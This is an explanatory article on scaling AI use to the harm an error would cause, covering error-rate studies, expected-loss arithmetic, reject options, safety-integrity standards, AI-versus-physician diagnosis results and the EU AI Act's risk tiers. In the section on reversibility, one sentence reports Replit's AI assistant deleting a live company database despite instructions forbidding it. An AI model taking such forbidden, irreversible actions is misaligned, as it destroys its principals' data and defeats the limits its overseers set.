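# Matching AI deployment to how costly an error would be

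## What does it mean to match AI use to the cost of an error?

Matching AI use to the cost of an error means deciding where a system may work, and under what checks, based on the harm a wrong output would cause, whether in money, health, rights or time. That harm depends on what people do with the output. The principle is much older than AI. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Seat-back screens aren't held to that standard because a broken screen does little harm.

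When software is built for a single job, that job determines how much harm an error can do. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many jobs, so the same error rate can lead to harms that differ by orders of magnitude. It can suggest a film, draft the letter that tells a family doctor what happened to a patient in hospital, and advise a parent on insulin for a diabetic child. Suppose it gets two outputs in a hundred wrong in each job. Out of every hundred, two viewers then search for a film that their streaming service doesn't carry, two patients go home with a letter that leaves out a drug, and two children may get a dose that pushes their blood sugar dangerously low.

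Researchers have measured something close to each of these. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films based on the viewing histories of about 300 people, and 0.6% to 2.7% of the suggestions were not in the catalogue. At a Dutch academic hospital, clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each with one written by a physician and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, report that both reviewers rejected 3.1% of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. The reviewers did not have the full patient records, so they could have missed a plausible invention.

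The insulin figures are far worse. Rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for several hours, so a second dose soon after the first can be dangerous. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed simulated caregiver questions to models and counted how often each advised an immediate dose without adequately warning about insulin still active in the child's body. The share ranged from 34.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. These figures count missing warnings, and no real child received a dose, so they aren't directly comparable to a rejected letter or a missing film. Still, nothing in these results suggests that models make fewer errors when the errors could do more harm.

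### Why the errors are hard to predict

In practice, a hospital cannot tell which AI outputs are wrong and use only the rest, partly because wrong answers read just as well as right ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's non-correct responses that were outright wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. The most accurate model on the test, Claude Fable 5.1, was not the one that most reliably declined when it lacked the answer. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, on a set from which the testers had removed questions that had become too easy, but it was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, which ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 14%.

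Training is part of the explanation. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises research that links invented answers to training that encourages models to respond even when uncertain. The research also finds that invented answers are concentrated in topics that are rare in the training data. Medicine and law are full of rare terms, and people who ask a chatbot about them are often the least able to check the reply.

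Performance is also uneven across tasks that look alike to a person. When Ravikumar asked the same four models to recommend toys from Amazon's catalogue instead of films, the share of suggestions outside the catalogue rose to between 49.3% and 61.0%. The models' stated confidence barely changed. Across films, toys and local businesses, it averaged between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of suggestions actually in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Someone who had tried the system on films for a month would have learned nothing useful about how well it recommends toys. *Jagged competence* is the name for this mix of strong performance and failures on particular inputs. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) argues that it is hard to explain because, in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the system carries them out.

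A model may also give different answers to the same question. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested fourteen commercial deployments, including versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each deployment received 70 requests, each sent five times a day on two days, asking whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement. Twelve of the fourteen changed their verdict on at least one request. Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own interface, did so on 11 of the 70 within a single day. In one case it answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times, and at most one of those verdicts can be right. Suzuki's company built a rival system, but there is little room for bias in checking whether two verdicts match. The rival system returned identical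 outputs every time, though they could all be wrong, because Suzuki measured repeatability and not correctness. *User Beware*, by Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, found the same instability in a higher-stakes setting, where free chatbots gave confident but irreproducible advice on antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys.

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest measurement of 2026. They tested fifteen models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as *agents*, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking database. They ran every task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time, so an agent that succeeds in four runs of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for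 every model. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction, although most handled simulated technical faults well. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only a little.

Recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning that when they state 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that states 80% on every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% it got wrong. To help with that, confidence has to be higher on successes than on failures. Rabanser and colleagues found progress on this in customer service tasks but almost none in general research tasks. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found a similar limit. Models could pick out the very hardest problems but not much else. Their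 accuracy was flat at about 67% across the half of the problems they rated easiest and fell to 38% on the quarter they rated hardest.

An average error rate from testing is little help in predicting whether the next output will be wrong, but people can still judge what would happen if it were.

### What an error costs

*Severity* is how bad the harm is if an error takes effect, and it can vary within a single page. Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, had family doctors rate 120 pairs of reports from a Spanish hospital. The AI drafts scored higher overall, 8.14 to 7.30 out of ten, with one of their largest gains in family history. They scored lower on one item, allergies, where the model tended to insert a stock phrase that left it unclear whether anyone had checked. A thin family history is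 an inconvenience, but a wrong line about allergies can lead to a prescription that harms the patient. The doctors knew which reports came from the AI, so the overall margin deserves some caution, but the higher average still came with a worse result on the item where a mistake does the most damage.

An error can also do more harm when more people are exposed to it. A made-up reference in a student's notes misleads one student, but in a published article it can mislead every reader who relies on it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched four large collections of papers for citations that match no known work and compared their rate before and after language models came into use.

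Matching AI use to the cost of an error includes considering how likely someone is to notice the error in time. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a trial of AI-written chart summaries with ten physicians, in which one summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" where the record had "moderate". The sentence reads well, so only a reader who checks the record will catch the mistake. Omissions, which the physicians reported more often than inventions, are even harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to question. Detection also depends on who is reading. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* concludes that professional review intercepts most invented content in tools for clinicians, but reports no such interception in the patient-facing systems it covers.

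Some errors can be undone, but others, such as injecting the wrong dose of insulin, cannot. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which the AI assistant of Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live company database despite instructions forbidding it. Recovering from such a deletion takes an afternoon if there is a recent backup, but otherwise the data are lost.

The last factor is who bears the harm. If the caregiver who asks a chatbot about insulin follows wrong advice, the child who receives the dose is the one at risk. People who would be harmed by their own errors have a reason to be careful and some say in the risk, but the child has neither.

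These factors interact. A severe error takes only a minute of a nurse's time if the nurse catches it, and a trivial one may add up to serious harm if it reaches ten million people. The usual way to combine the factors is to calculate the expected loss, which is how often errors occur multiplied by their average harm. But a low average can hide a disastrous error. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 visits with older models, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, which doesn't rule out that one of them was disastrous. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says it is common for most of an agent's failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. Their severity scale gives a minor violation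 a weight of 0.25 and a grave one a weight of 1. That four-to-one range may be enough to rank mistakes within a customer service job, but it is much too narrow to compare a wrong refund with a child in a coma.

### Who is involved, and for what purpose

Four parties recur in such cases. The *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market under its name. The *deployer* uses it in its own work. The *user* is the person who operates it, and the *affected person* is whoever the output is about. In the Dutch hospital, each role belonged to a different party. Epic, which makes health record software, provided the drafting tool, built on a model from another provider, OpenAI. The hospital deployed the tool, physicians use it, and patients are affected. Knowledge is split among these parties. Mehri and colleagues could neither change the model nor publish the exact instructions that Epic gives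 it, while Epic does not know the patients on a given ward. When a parent consults a chatbot at home, the only parties are the provider, the parent and the child, and there is no hospital to set up a check.

A system's *intended purpose* is the use that its provider states or implies in instructions, marketing, terms and technical documents. Mehri and colleagues write that the hospital's tool is for documentation, not diagnosis or treatment, and therefore does not count as a medical device under European rules. The stated purpose can thus decide which legal duties apply, even though the underlying model could answer a question about insulin as readily as it drafts a letter.

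Error is also different from misuse. In a case of error, the person wants a correct and harmless result and does not get it. Someone who deliberately misuses a model, for example by asking for help breaking into a bank's computers, wants the harm, so a more accurate model makes matters worse. The two problems need different remedies, and this discussion covers only accidental error. Rabanser and colleagues also leave deliberate attacks out of their tests. If a parent asks a general chatbot about a dose and gets a wrong answer, that is an error because the parent wanted the right one, even if the provider never planned for the question or its terms forbid it.

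### Where the matching happens

Lawmakers, medical device regulators and AI companies now try to match uses of AI to how much harm an error could do. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses into risk tiers and imposes stricter requirements where lawmakers expected worse harm. Medical device regulators grade software by what a wrong output could do to a patient. AI companies write usage policies that forbid some high-stakes uses of their models and attach conditions to others.

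Each of these requires somebody to judge the cost of an error before it happens. That seems feasible for a tool that only drafts discharge letters, because the job is fixed, the readers are known, and a hospital can list what might go wrong. It is harder for a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, because its users choose the job after its release. Even within one job, the risk can depend on details that no provider controls. Healey and colleagues found that when the caregiver's question mentioned a recent insulin dose or meal, the dangerous advice became very rare in all four models they tested that way. A legislator, regulator or company can't know in advance whether a parent at home will think to mention it.

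## How reliable must a system be for a given cost of error?

The simplest approach compares the expected loss from errors with the benefit of using the system. Suppose each use brings a benefit *b*, the output is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong output causes a loss *L* if it takes effect. Unreviewed use is then worth *b* − *pL* on average. A person could instead check each output first, which costs *r* and catches a share *c* of the errors (the *catch rate*). Errors then take effect with probability *p*(1 − *c*), so reviewed use is worth *b* − *r* − *p*(1 − *c*)*L* on average. The deployer should choose the option with the higher value, or not use the system if both values are negative.

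This example uses invented numbers to show how the choice changes with the loss per error, the only input that differs between the rows. Suppose an AI draft of a letter saves €6 of a clerk's time, one draft in a hundred contains an error, a check costs €3, and the checker catches 80% of the errors.

| Loss per error | Worth without review | Worth with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €5.50 | €2.90 | Use without review |
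| €500 | €1.00 | €2.00 | Use with review |
| €5,000 | −€44.00 | −€7.00 | Do not use |

Checking a hundred letters costs €300. If each error costs €50, the check prevents €40 of harm on average. At €500 per error, it prevents €400 of harm, so it pays for itself. At €5,000, it prevents €4,000, but the errors the checker misses still cost an average of €10 per letter, which is more than the letter is worth.

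Review prevents an average loss of *pcL*, so it pays once *L* exceeds *r*/(*pc*), which is €3 divided by 0.008, or €375. Reviewed use stops being worthwhile when the average loss from missed errors exceeds the benefit left after paying the checker. That happens when *L* exceeds (*b* − *r*)/(*p*(1 − *c*)), which is €3 divided by 0.002, or €1,500. The best choice is therefore use without review below €375, use with review from €375 to €1,500, and no use above that.

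The middle tier exists only if *r* is less than *cb*, so a check must cost less than the catch rate times the benefit. In the example, the limit is €4.80. If the checker caught only half of the errors, both boundaries would move to €600, and review would not be the best choice at any loss. The case for a rule requiring human review therefore depends on the catch rate, which has to be measured.

The same expressions give the maximum error rates for a given loss. Reviewed use is worthwhile if the error rate is below (*b* − *r*)/((1 − *c*)*L*), and review becomes unnecessary below *r*/(*cL*). At €5,000 per error, these limits are 0.3% and 0.075%. Both are inversely proportional to the loss, so if an error costs ten times as much, the allowed error rate is a tenth as high.

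### Referring only the risky cases

So far every letter has had the same chance of containing an error. Suppose instead that half the letters are simple, with an error rate of 0.2%, and half are complicated, with a rate of 1.8%, so the average is still 1%. At €500 per error, the best policy is now to send the simple letters unchecked and review only the complicated ones, which yields an average of €3.10 per letter instead of €2. At €5,000 per error, using AI was not worthwhile when every letter had a 1% error rate. Now the deployer can use AI with review for the simple letters, gaining €1 on each, and write the complicated ones without AI.

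C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in 1970. If a system answers, the expected loss is its probability of error times the cost of an error. If it refers the case to a person who always gets it right, the loss is the cost of the referral. The system should therefore refer a case whenever its probability of error exceeds the referral cost divided by the error cost. If a referral costs €3 and an error costs €500, the system should refer cases where its probability of error is above 0.6%. If the person catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 0.75%, because a referral then prevents fewer errors.

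Researchers call this a *reject option*. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey decades of work on it in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and point out that referral can cost too much to be worthwhile. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is wrong half the time, so a referral that costs more than half as much as an error is never worth making. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of the rule that lets the referral cost vary from case to case, which would suit a hospital where the specialist is on site by day and an hour away at night.

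Chow's rule needs the true probability that each answer is wrong, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Suppose a model estimates its risk of error at 0.5% when the true risk is 5%. If the limit for answering unaided is 0.6%, the model answers, and the expected loss is €25 on a case that a €3 referral would have settled.

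A system's estimates of how likely it is to be right don't have to be exact everywhere. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, so the system should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. It should answer at both 88% and 96%, so mistaking one for the other doesn't change the decision. Hendrickx and colleagues add that a score that only ranks cases in the right order is often enough, since the deployer can then choose a cut-off.

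When errors are costly, the cut-off for answering is close to 100%. If a referral costs €3 and an error costs €5,000, a system has to answer when it is 99.95% likely to be right but refer the case when it is 99.9% likely. Ravikumar's tests showed that the stated confidence of current language models is far less precise than that.

A single cut-off also works only if a given confidence score means the same thing for every kind of case. When it doesn't, the remedies Hendrickx and colleagues describe are to set separate cut-offs for different kinds of case or to recalibrate the scores. They also distinguish between ambiguous cases and cases unlike anything in the training data. A system can be wrong with high confidence on an unfamiliar case, so some designs add a separate filter that measures how unusual each case is before it reaches the system. For a chatbot, that filter would have to recognise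 an unusual question about insulin among millions of ordinary ones.

### How safety engineers set the required reliability

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have long had to turn the severity of an accident into a number. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, they compare how often an accident would happen without the shutdown system to how often they can tolerate one. If the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and an explosion is tolerable once in 20,000 years, the system may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act.

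The standard divides the required reliability into four *safety integrity levels*. It uses one measure for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency valve, and another for those that work often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
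| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The tank needs level 3. Each level allows a tenth as many failures as the one below it. Similarly, under the expected-loss formula, a system must be ten times as reliable if an error causes ten times the loss. A tool that is wrong once in a hundred uses would reach only level 1.

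Even that comparison is too favorable to the tool. The failure ranges suit hardware, which breaks at random and whose failure rate engineers can calculate from data on its parts. Software faults are present from the start and show up when an input triggers them. For software, the standard therefore prescribes design and testing methods that become stricter with each level. Those methods assume that engineers can specify what the program should do and trace how it does it, which they can't do in nearly as much detail for a language model.

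ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, rates a possible failure on three factors. *Severity* is how bad the injuries would be, from none to life-threatening or fatal. *Exposure* is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would matter. *Controllability* is how likely the driver or someone else is to avoid the harm once the failure happens. A table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, or into no special requirement. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets the worst rating on all three, which puts it at level D. The standard's target for that level is less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. If most drivers could still bring the car to a safe stop, the level would drop to C.

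Controllability serves roughly the same purpose as the catch rate in the formula, and including it is a strength of the method. Wrong insulin advice would get a poor controllability rating, because the caregiver who asks for advice usually can't tell that it is wrong. The ratings are coarse, though, and critics of such grids argue that they can misrank risks.

### What testing can show

A required error rate is useful only if somebody can show that the system meets it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% only when *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore use 3/*n* as an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A hundred trials with no failures show only that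 the rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one.

Someone also has to check each trial for errors. At €3 a check, checking 300,000 trials costs €900,000. If the checkers miss a fifth of the errors, as in the earlier example, the tester needs 375,000 trials to support the same conclusion. The US aviation regulator's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing that an aircraft meets this limit would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. Aircraft makers can't test for that long, so they calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts and from backups that fail independently. A language model has no such parts, so its failure rate can't be calculated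 this way.

Software is easier to test many times than aircraft, since a developer can run a model on a million questions overnight. But the trials have to be independent. If a program generates the million questions from 300 templates, the tester may learn little more than from 300 questions, because a model that handles one version of a template will often handle the rest.

The bound also fails when real use differs from the test. Suppose a system completes 300,000 trials without an error, but one real question in a hundred is of a kind the test left out, and the system gets a tenth of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate the test seemed to establish. This is a realistic worry for general-purpose systems, since the models Ravikumar tested did well on films and badly on toys. A provider that replaces the model also has to start counting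 trials again, unless it can show that the new version fails in no new ways.

Testing can support modest claims about narrow uses. A hospital that wants to show an error rate below 0.3% on its own discharge letters needs about 1,000 error-free trials on a representative sample, which is feasible. The number of trials required rises in proportion to the cost of an error, so the evidence is hardest to get for high-stakes uses, which need it most.

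### What the average leaves out

A small chance of a disaster can have the same expected loss as a steady series of small losses. Suppose a hospital group uses a tool a million times a year, each use brings a benefit of €6, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of an error that costs €300 million. The expected loss is €3 per use, so by this measure the tool is worth using. Over ten years, however, the group has nearly a one in ten chance of a loss five times as large as everything the tool earns in that time. If that loss would close its hospitals, the group couldn't keep using the tool long enough to recover the money. Deaths raise a similar problem because later benefits can't compensate the person who died. Aviation regulators cap how often the worst outcomes may happen, whatever the benefit. A deployer can do the same by applying the expected-loss formula only to uses that already meet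 such a cap.

The formula also covers only one use at a time, so it leaves out the effect of errors that many users share. If a thousand doctors each misremember a dose now and then, their mistakes fall on different drugs and different days. If they all consult the same model and it has the dose wrong, they all make the same mistake in the same week. The expected number of errors may be the same, but the harm can be greater, because a poisoning ward that can handle ten patients can't handle a thousand. Shared errors also weaken checks. Two independent checkers who each miss one error in a hundred will both miss only one in 10,000. If both checkers are copies of the same model, they may still both miss close to one in a hundred. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and IEC 61508 requires them to allow for it when they add backups.

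The formula also ignores who bears the loss. Suppose that an error in the letter that saves €6 costs the patient €5,000 but costs the clinic only €50 in handling the complaint. Going by the first row of the table, the clinic sends its letters unchecked and gains €5.50 on each. When the patient's loss is included, each letter loses €44.50 overall. The clinic's arithmetic is correct, but its *L* is wrong because it omits the patient's loss. Even if the total were positive, the patient could object to bearing a risk they hadn't agreed to so that someone else could save money, and the formula has no term for that objection.

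These three omissions mostly make AI look safer than it is, but the last can do the opposite. The formula gives "do not use" a value of zero, even though a person usually does the job when the system isn't used, and that person makes mistakes too. If the person's error rate is *q*, the system's advantage over the person is *b* + (*q* − *p*)*L*. When the person errs more often than the system, a higher cost of error strengthens the case for the system, contrary to the usual intuition that the highest stakes call for keeping AI out.

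### Comparison with doctors

Diagnosis may already be such a case. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, that compared generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, the company's diagnostic system. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records. The doctor or the system started with limited information about the patient and could ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. One AI program supplied the answers from the patient's record, and another graded the diagnosis against the documented outcome.

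MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of the journal cases, while physicians who could consult reference materials were right on 36.1%. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references scored 22% on the journal cases, so the size of the system's lead depends a good deal on what help the doctors have.

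The system's structure matters as well as the underlying model. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts the tool's step-by-step method with that of most medical AI, which takes in all the findings at once. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, Nori, Daswani and colleagues have a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the most likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading candidate, and a third objects to tests that would reveal too little for their cost.

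In one case, a patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of 3,431 dollars. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for 795 dollars.

With these results, whether the formula favours using MAI-DxO depends on the baseline. The system was wrong on 19.7% of the emergency cases, which at an illustrative €500 per wrong diagnosis is an expected loss of about €99 per patient. A rule that valued the alternative at zero would therefore reject the system. But the physicians were wrong on 53.2%, for an expected loss of €266. If the results carried over to a hospital, withholding the system would cost about €167 per patient, or ten times as much if a wrong diagnosis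 cost €5,000.

It is uncertain whether the results would carry over, partly because the formula depends on how bad each mistake is, while the accuracy figures count all mistakes alike. Nori and colleagues graded diagnoses on a five-point scale, where the lowest score meant that following the diagnosis would probably lead to harmful care. But their accuracy figure reduces the scale to right or wrong, so a system could be more accurate and still make more of the worst mistakes. Their journal cases also included no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often the system finds a disease in someone who has none. In ordinary practice, where many patients have nothing serious, those false alarms could be a large part of the harm.

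The studies also did not compare the system with the best diagnosis a hospital can offer. The physicians in the 2025 version were all generalists, who in practice would refer many such patients to specialists. EconoTimes points out that the 2026 study also did not include specialist teams or measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system while physicians independently assess the same patients.

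Other evidence from 2026 mostly favours the models. In a study of emergency room diagnoses, described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, while a doctor at the bedside also has to take in images, sounds and a patient's manner.

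HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School. They found that models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. This weakness is a safety concern because a dangerous condition left off the list may go untested until it is too late to treat.

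A better average score also complicates human review. The formula assumed that a checker only removes errors, but a checker who is less accurate than the system may also overrule correct answers. In the letter example at €500 per error, reviewed use was worth €2 per letter. If the checker introduced an error into one correct letter in 200, the added errors would cost about €2.50 per letter and turn that gain into a loss. The danger is greater when a diagnostic system is right far more often than the doctor who reviews it, and letting the doctor make the final decision could make patients worse off.

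The right comparison also depends on where the system is used. In a teaching hospital, the alternative is a team of specialists, whom nobody has yet tested against the system in this way. In a remote clinic, it may be one generalist with no colleague to ask, and for a parent at home at night, it may be a guess. The same system could therefore be worth using in the clinic but not in the hospital, even if its errors were equally frequent and harmful in both.

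## How does the EU AI Act sort AI uses by possible harm?

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based, and organisations that use AI in their work there. A parent who consults a chatbot at home has no duties under it. Its risk tiers are based on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to face discrimination, so an AI sales forecast is not high-risk even if an error in it could cost a company millions.

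Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. But the Act's risk tiers depend almost entirely on what a system is used for, so a provider can classify a system without measuring how often it is wrong.

### The tiers

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of the practices that Article 5 bans. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

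Most of these bans have little to do with error, since greater accuracy would not make the practices legal. An exception to one ban lets police use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, but they must first consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be if they did not use it. A simple expected-loss rule leaves out this comparison with the alternative.

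Below the bans are high-risk systems, which are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Article 6 sets out which systems these are.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image or text generators must mark the output as artificial. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13 2024*, a commentary on the Act, gives the risk of impersonation or deceit as the reason for covering chatbots. A chatbot that gives dangerously wrong advice about insulin can therefore comply with Article 50, as long as the user knows it is a chatbot.

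All other AI systems, such as film recommenders, have no duties specific to their tier, although all providers and deployers must take steps to help their staff understand the AI they work with. A system can also be subject to two sets of duties at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure that applicants know it is an AI.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks, but general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, according to their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A model has *systemic risk* if its capabilities match or exceed those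 of the most advanced models, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

A model's grade is little guide to how much harm an error would do in a given use. People can use the most capable model to write birthday cards, and an employer can use a small one to rank job applicants. A chatbot built on a model is itself an AI system, so the Act's use-based tiers apply to it. However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat the chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

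### The product route

Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk tier. The product route relies on the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, many of which are older than the AI Act. They cover medical devices, lifts, toys, pressure equipment, cars and aircraft, among other things. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a *safety component* of one, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before it goes on sale.

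Lifts, for example, require such a check. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that sends the nearest lift to shorten the wait is one only if its failure could hurt someone.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which it says was so unclear that it risked covering too many systems. Under the new wording, AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. However, another new paragraph says that such a system still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that adjusts a lift's speed to save energy is a safety component if a fault in it could send the lift past a floor with the doors open. This is one of the few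 places where the Act classifies a system directly by what happens when it fails.

The condition about independent checks relies on earlier product laws, which generally required an outside check for the more dangerous products, so the AI Act does not have to reassess the danger of products such as lifts. Under the amendment, products that need an outside check only because their radio signals might interfere with other equipment no longer meet the condition. For medical software, the device class determines whether an outside body must check it, so the medical rules largely determine the AI tier as well.

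High-risk products do not always get an outside check. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The amendment keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also follows standards covering all of the AI Act's technical requirements, but most of those standards do not exist yet.

The duties that come with being high-risk also depend on whether a product is in Section A or Section B of Annex I. Section A includes toys, lifts and medical devices, for which the AI Act's duties apply alongside the product law. Section B includes cars, trains and aircraft. Most of the Act does not apply to them directly, and equivalent requirements are supposed to be added to their product laws instead. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. An AI safety system on a factory robot can still be high-risk,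 but its maker will follow the machinery rules, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028.

### The eight areas of Annex III

The other route is Annex III, which lists particular high-risk uses in each of eight areas of life. The 2026 amendment did not change this list. The last column of the table illustrates what an error could do.

| Area | Examples of listed uses | What an error could do |
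|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions where this is legal | Police stop the wrong person |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | A town loses its water |
| Education | Deciding admissions, marking exams, detecting cheating | A student loses a university place |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal | A qualified applicant gets no interview |
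| Essential services | Judging eligibility for benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls | An ambulance arrives too late |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend | An innocent person becomes a suspect |
| Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum applications | A refugee has to return to danger |
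| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to interpret facts and law, influencing how people vote | A court misapplies the law |

All of these uses share one tier, even though their errors differ greatly in severity. The Act imposes the same duties for a tool that targets job adverts as for one that decides which emergency call gets the next ambulance. Safety engineers using IEC 61508 would almost certainly put the two at different levels. The Act leaves each provider to scale its precautions to the harm.

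Most of the list concerns decisions that institutions make about people, and it largely leaves out advice that people seek for themselves. The Act covers medical harm mainly through the product route, so an app that advises parents on insulin is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside check, and otherwise probably isn't. The Dutch hospital's tool for drafting discharge letters is not a medical device, and drafting letters about patients is not a listed use, so the tool falls outside both routes even though its errors can harm patients.

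### The exemptions

A system with a listed use is not always high-risk. Under Article 6(3), it escapes the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. That exemption applies if the provider intends the system for any of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a report;
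- detecting departures from past decisions, such as a teacher's marks that differ from the usual pattern, as long as the system does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review;
- preparing for an assessment, such as translating the documents that an official will read.

On a literal reading, meeting one of these conditions is enough. The provider describes the task but does not have to estimate how much harm a mistake could do.

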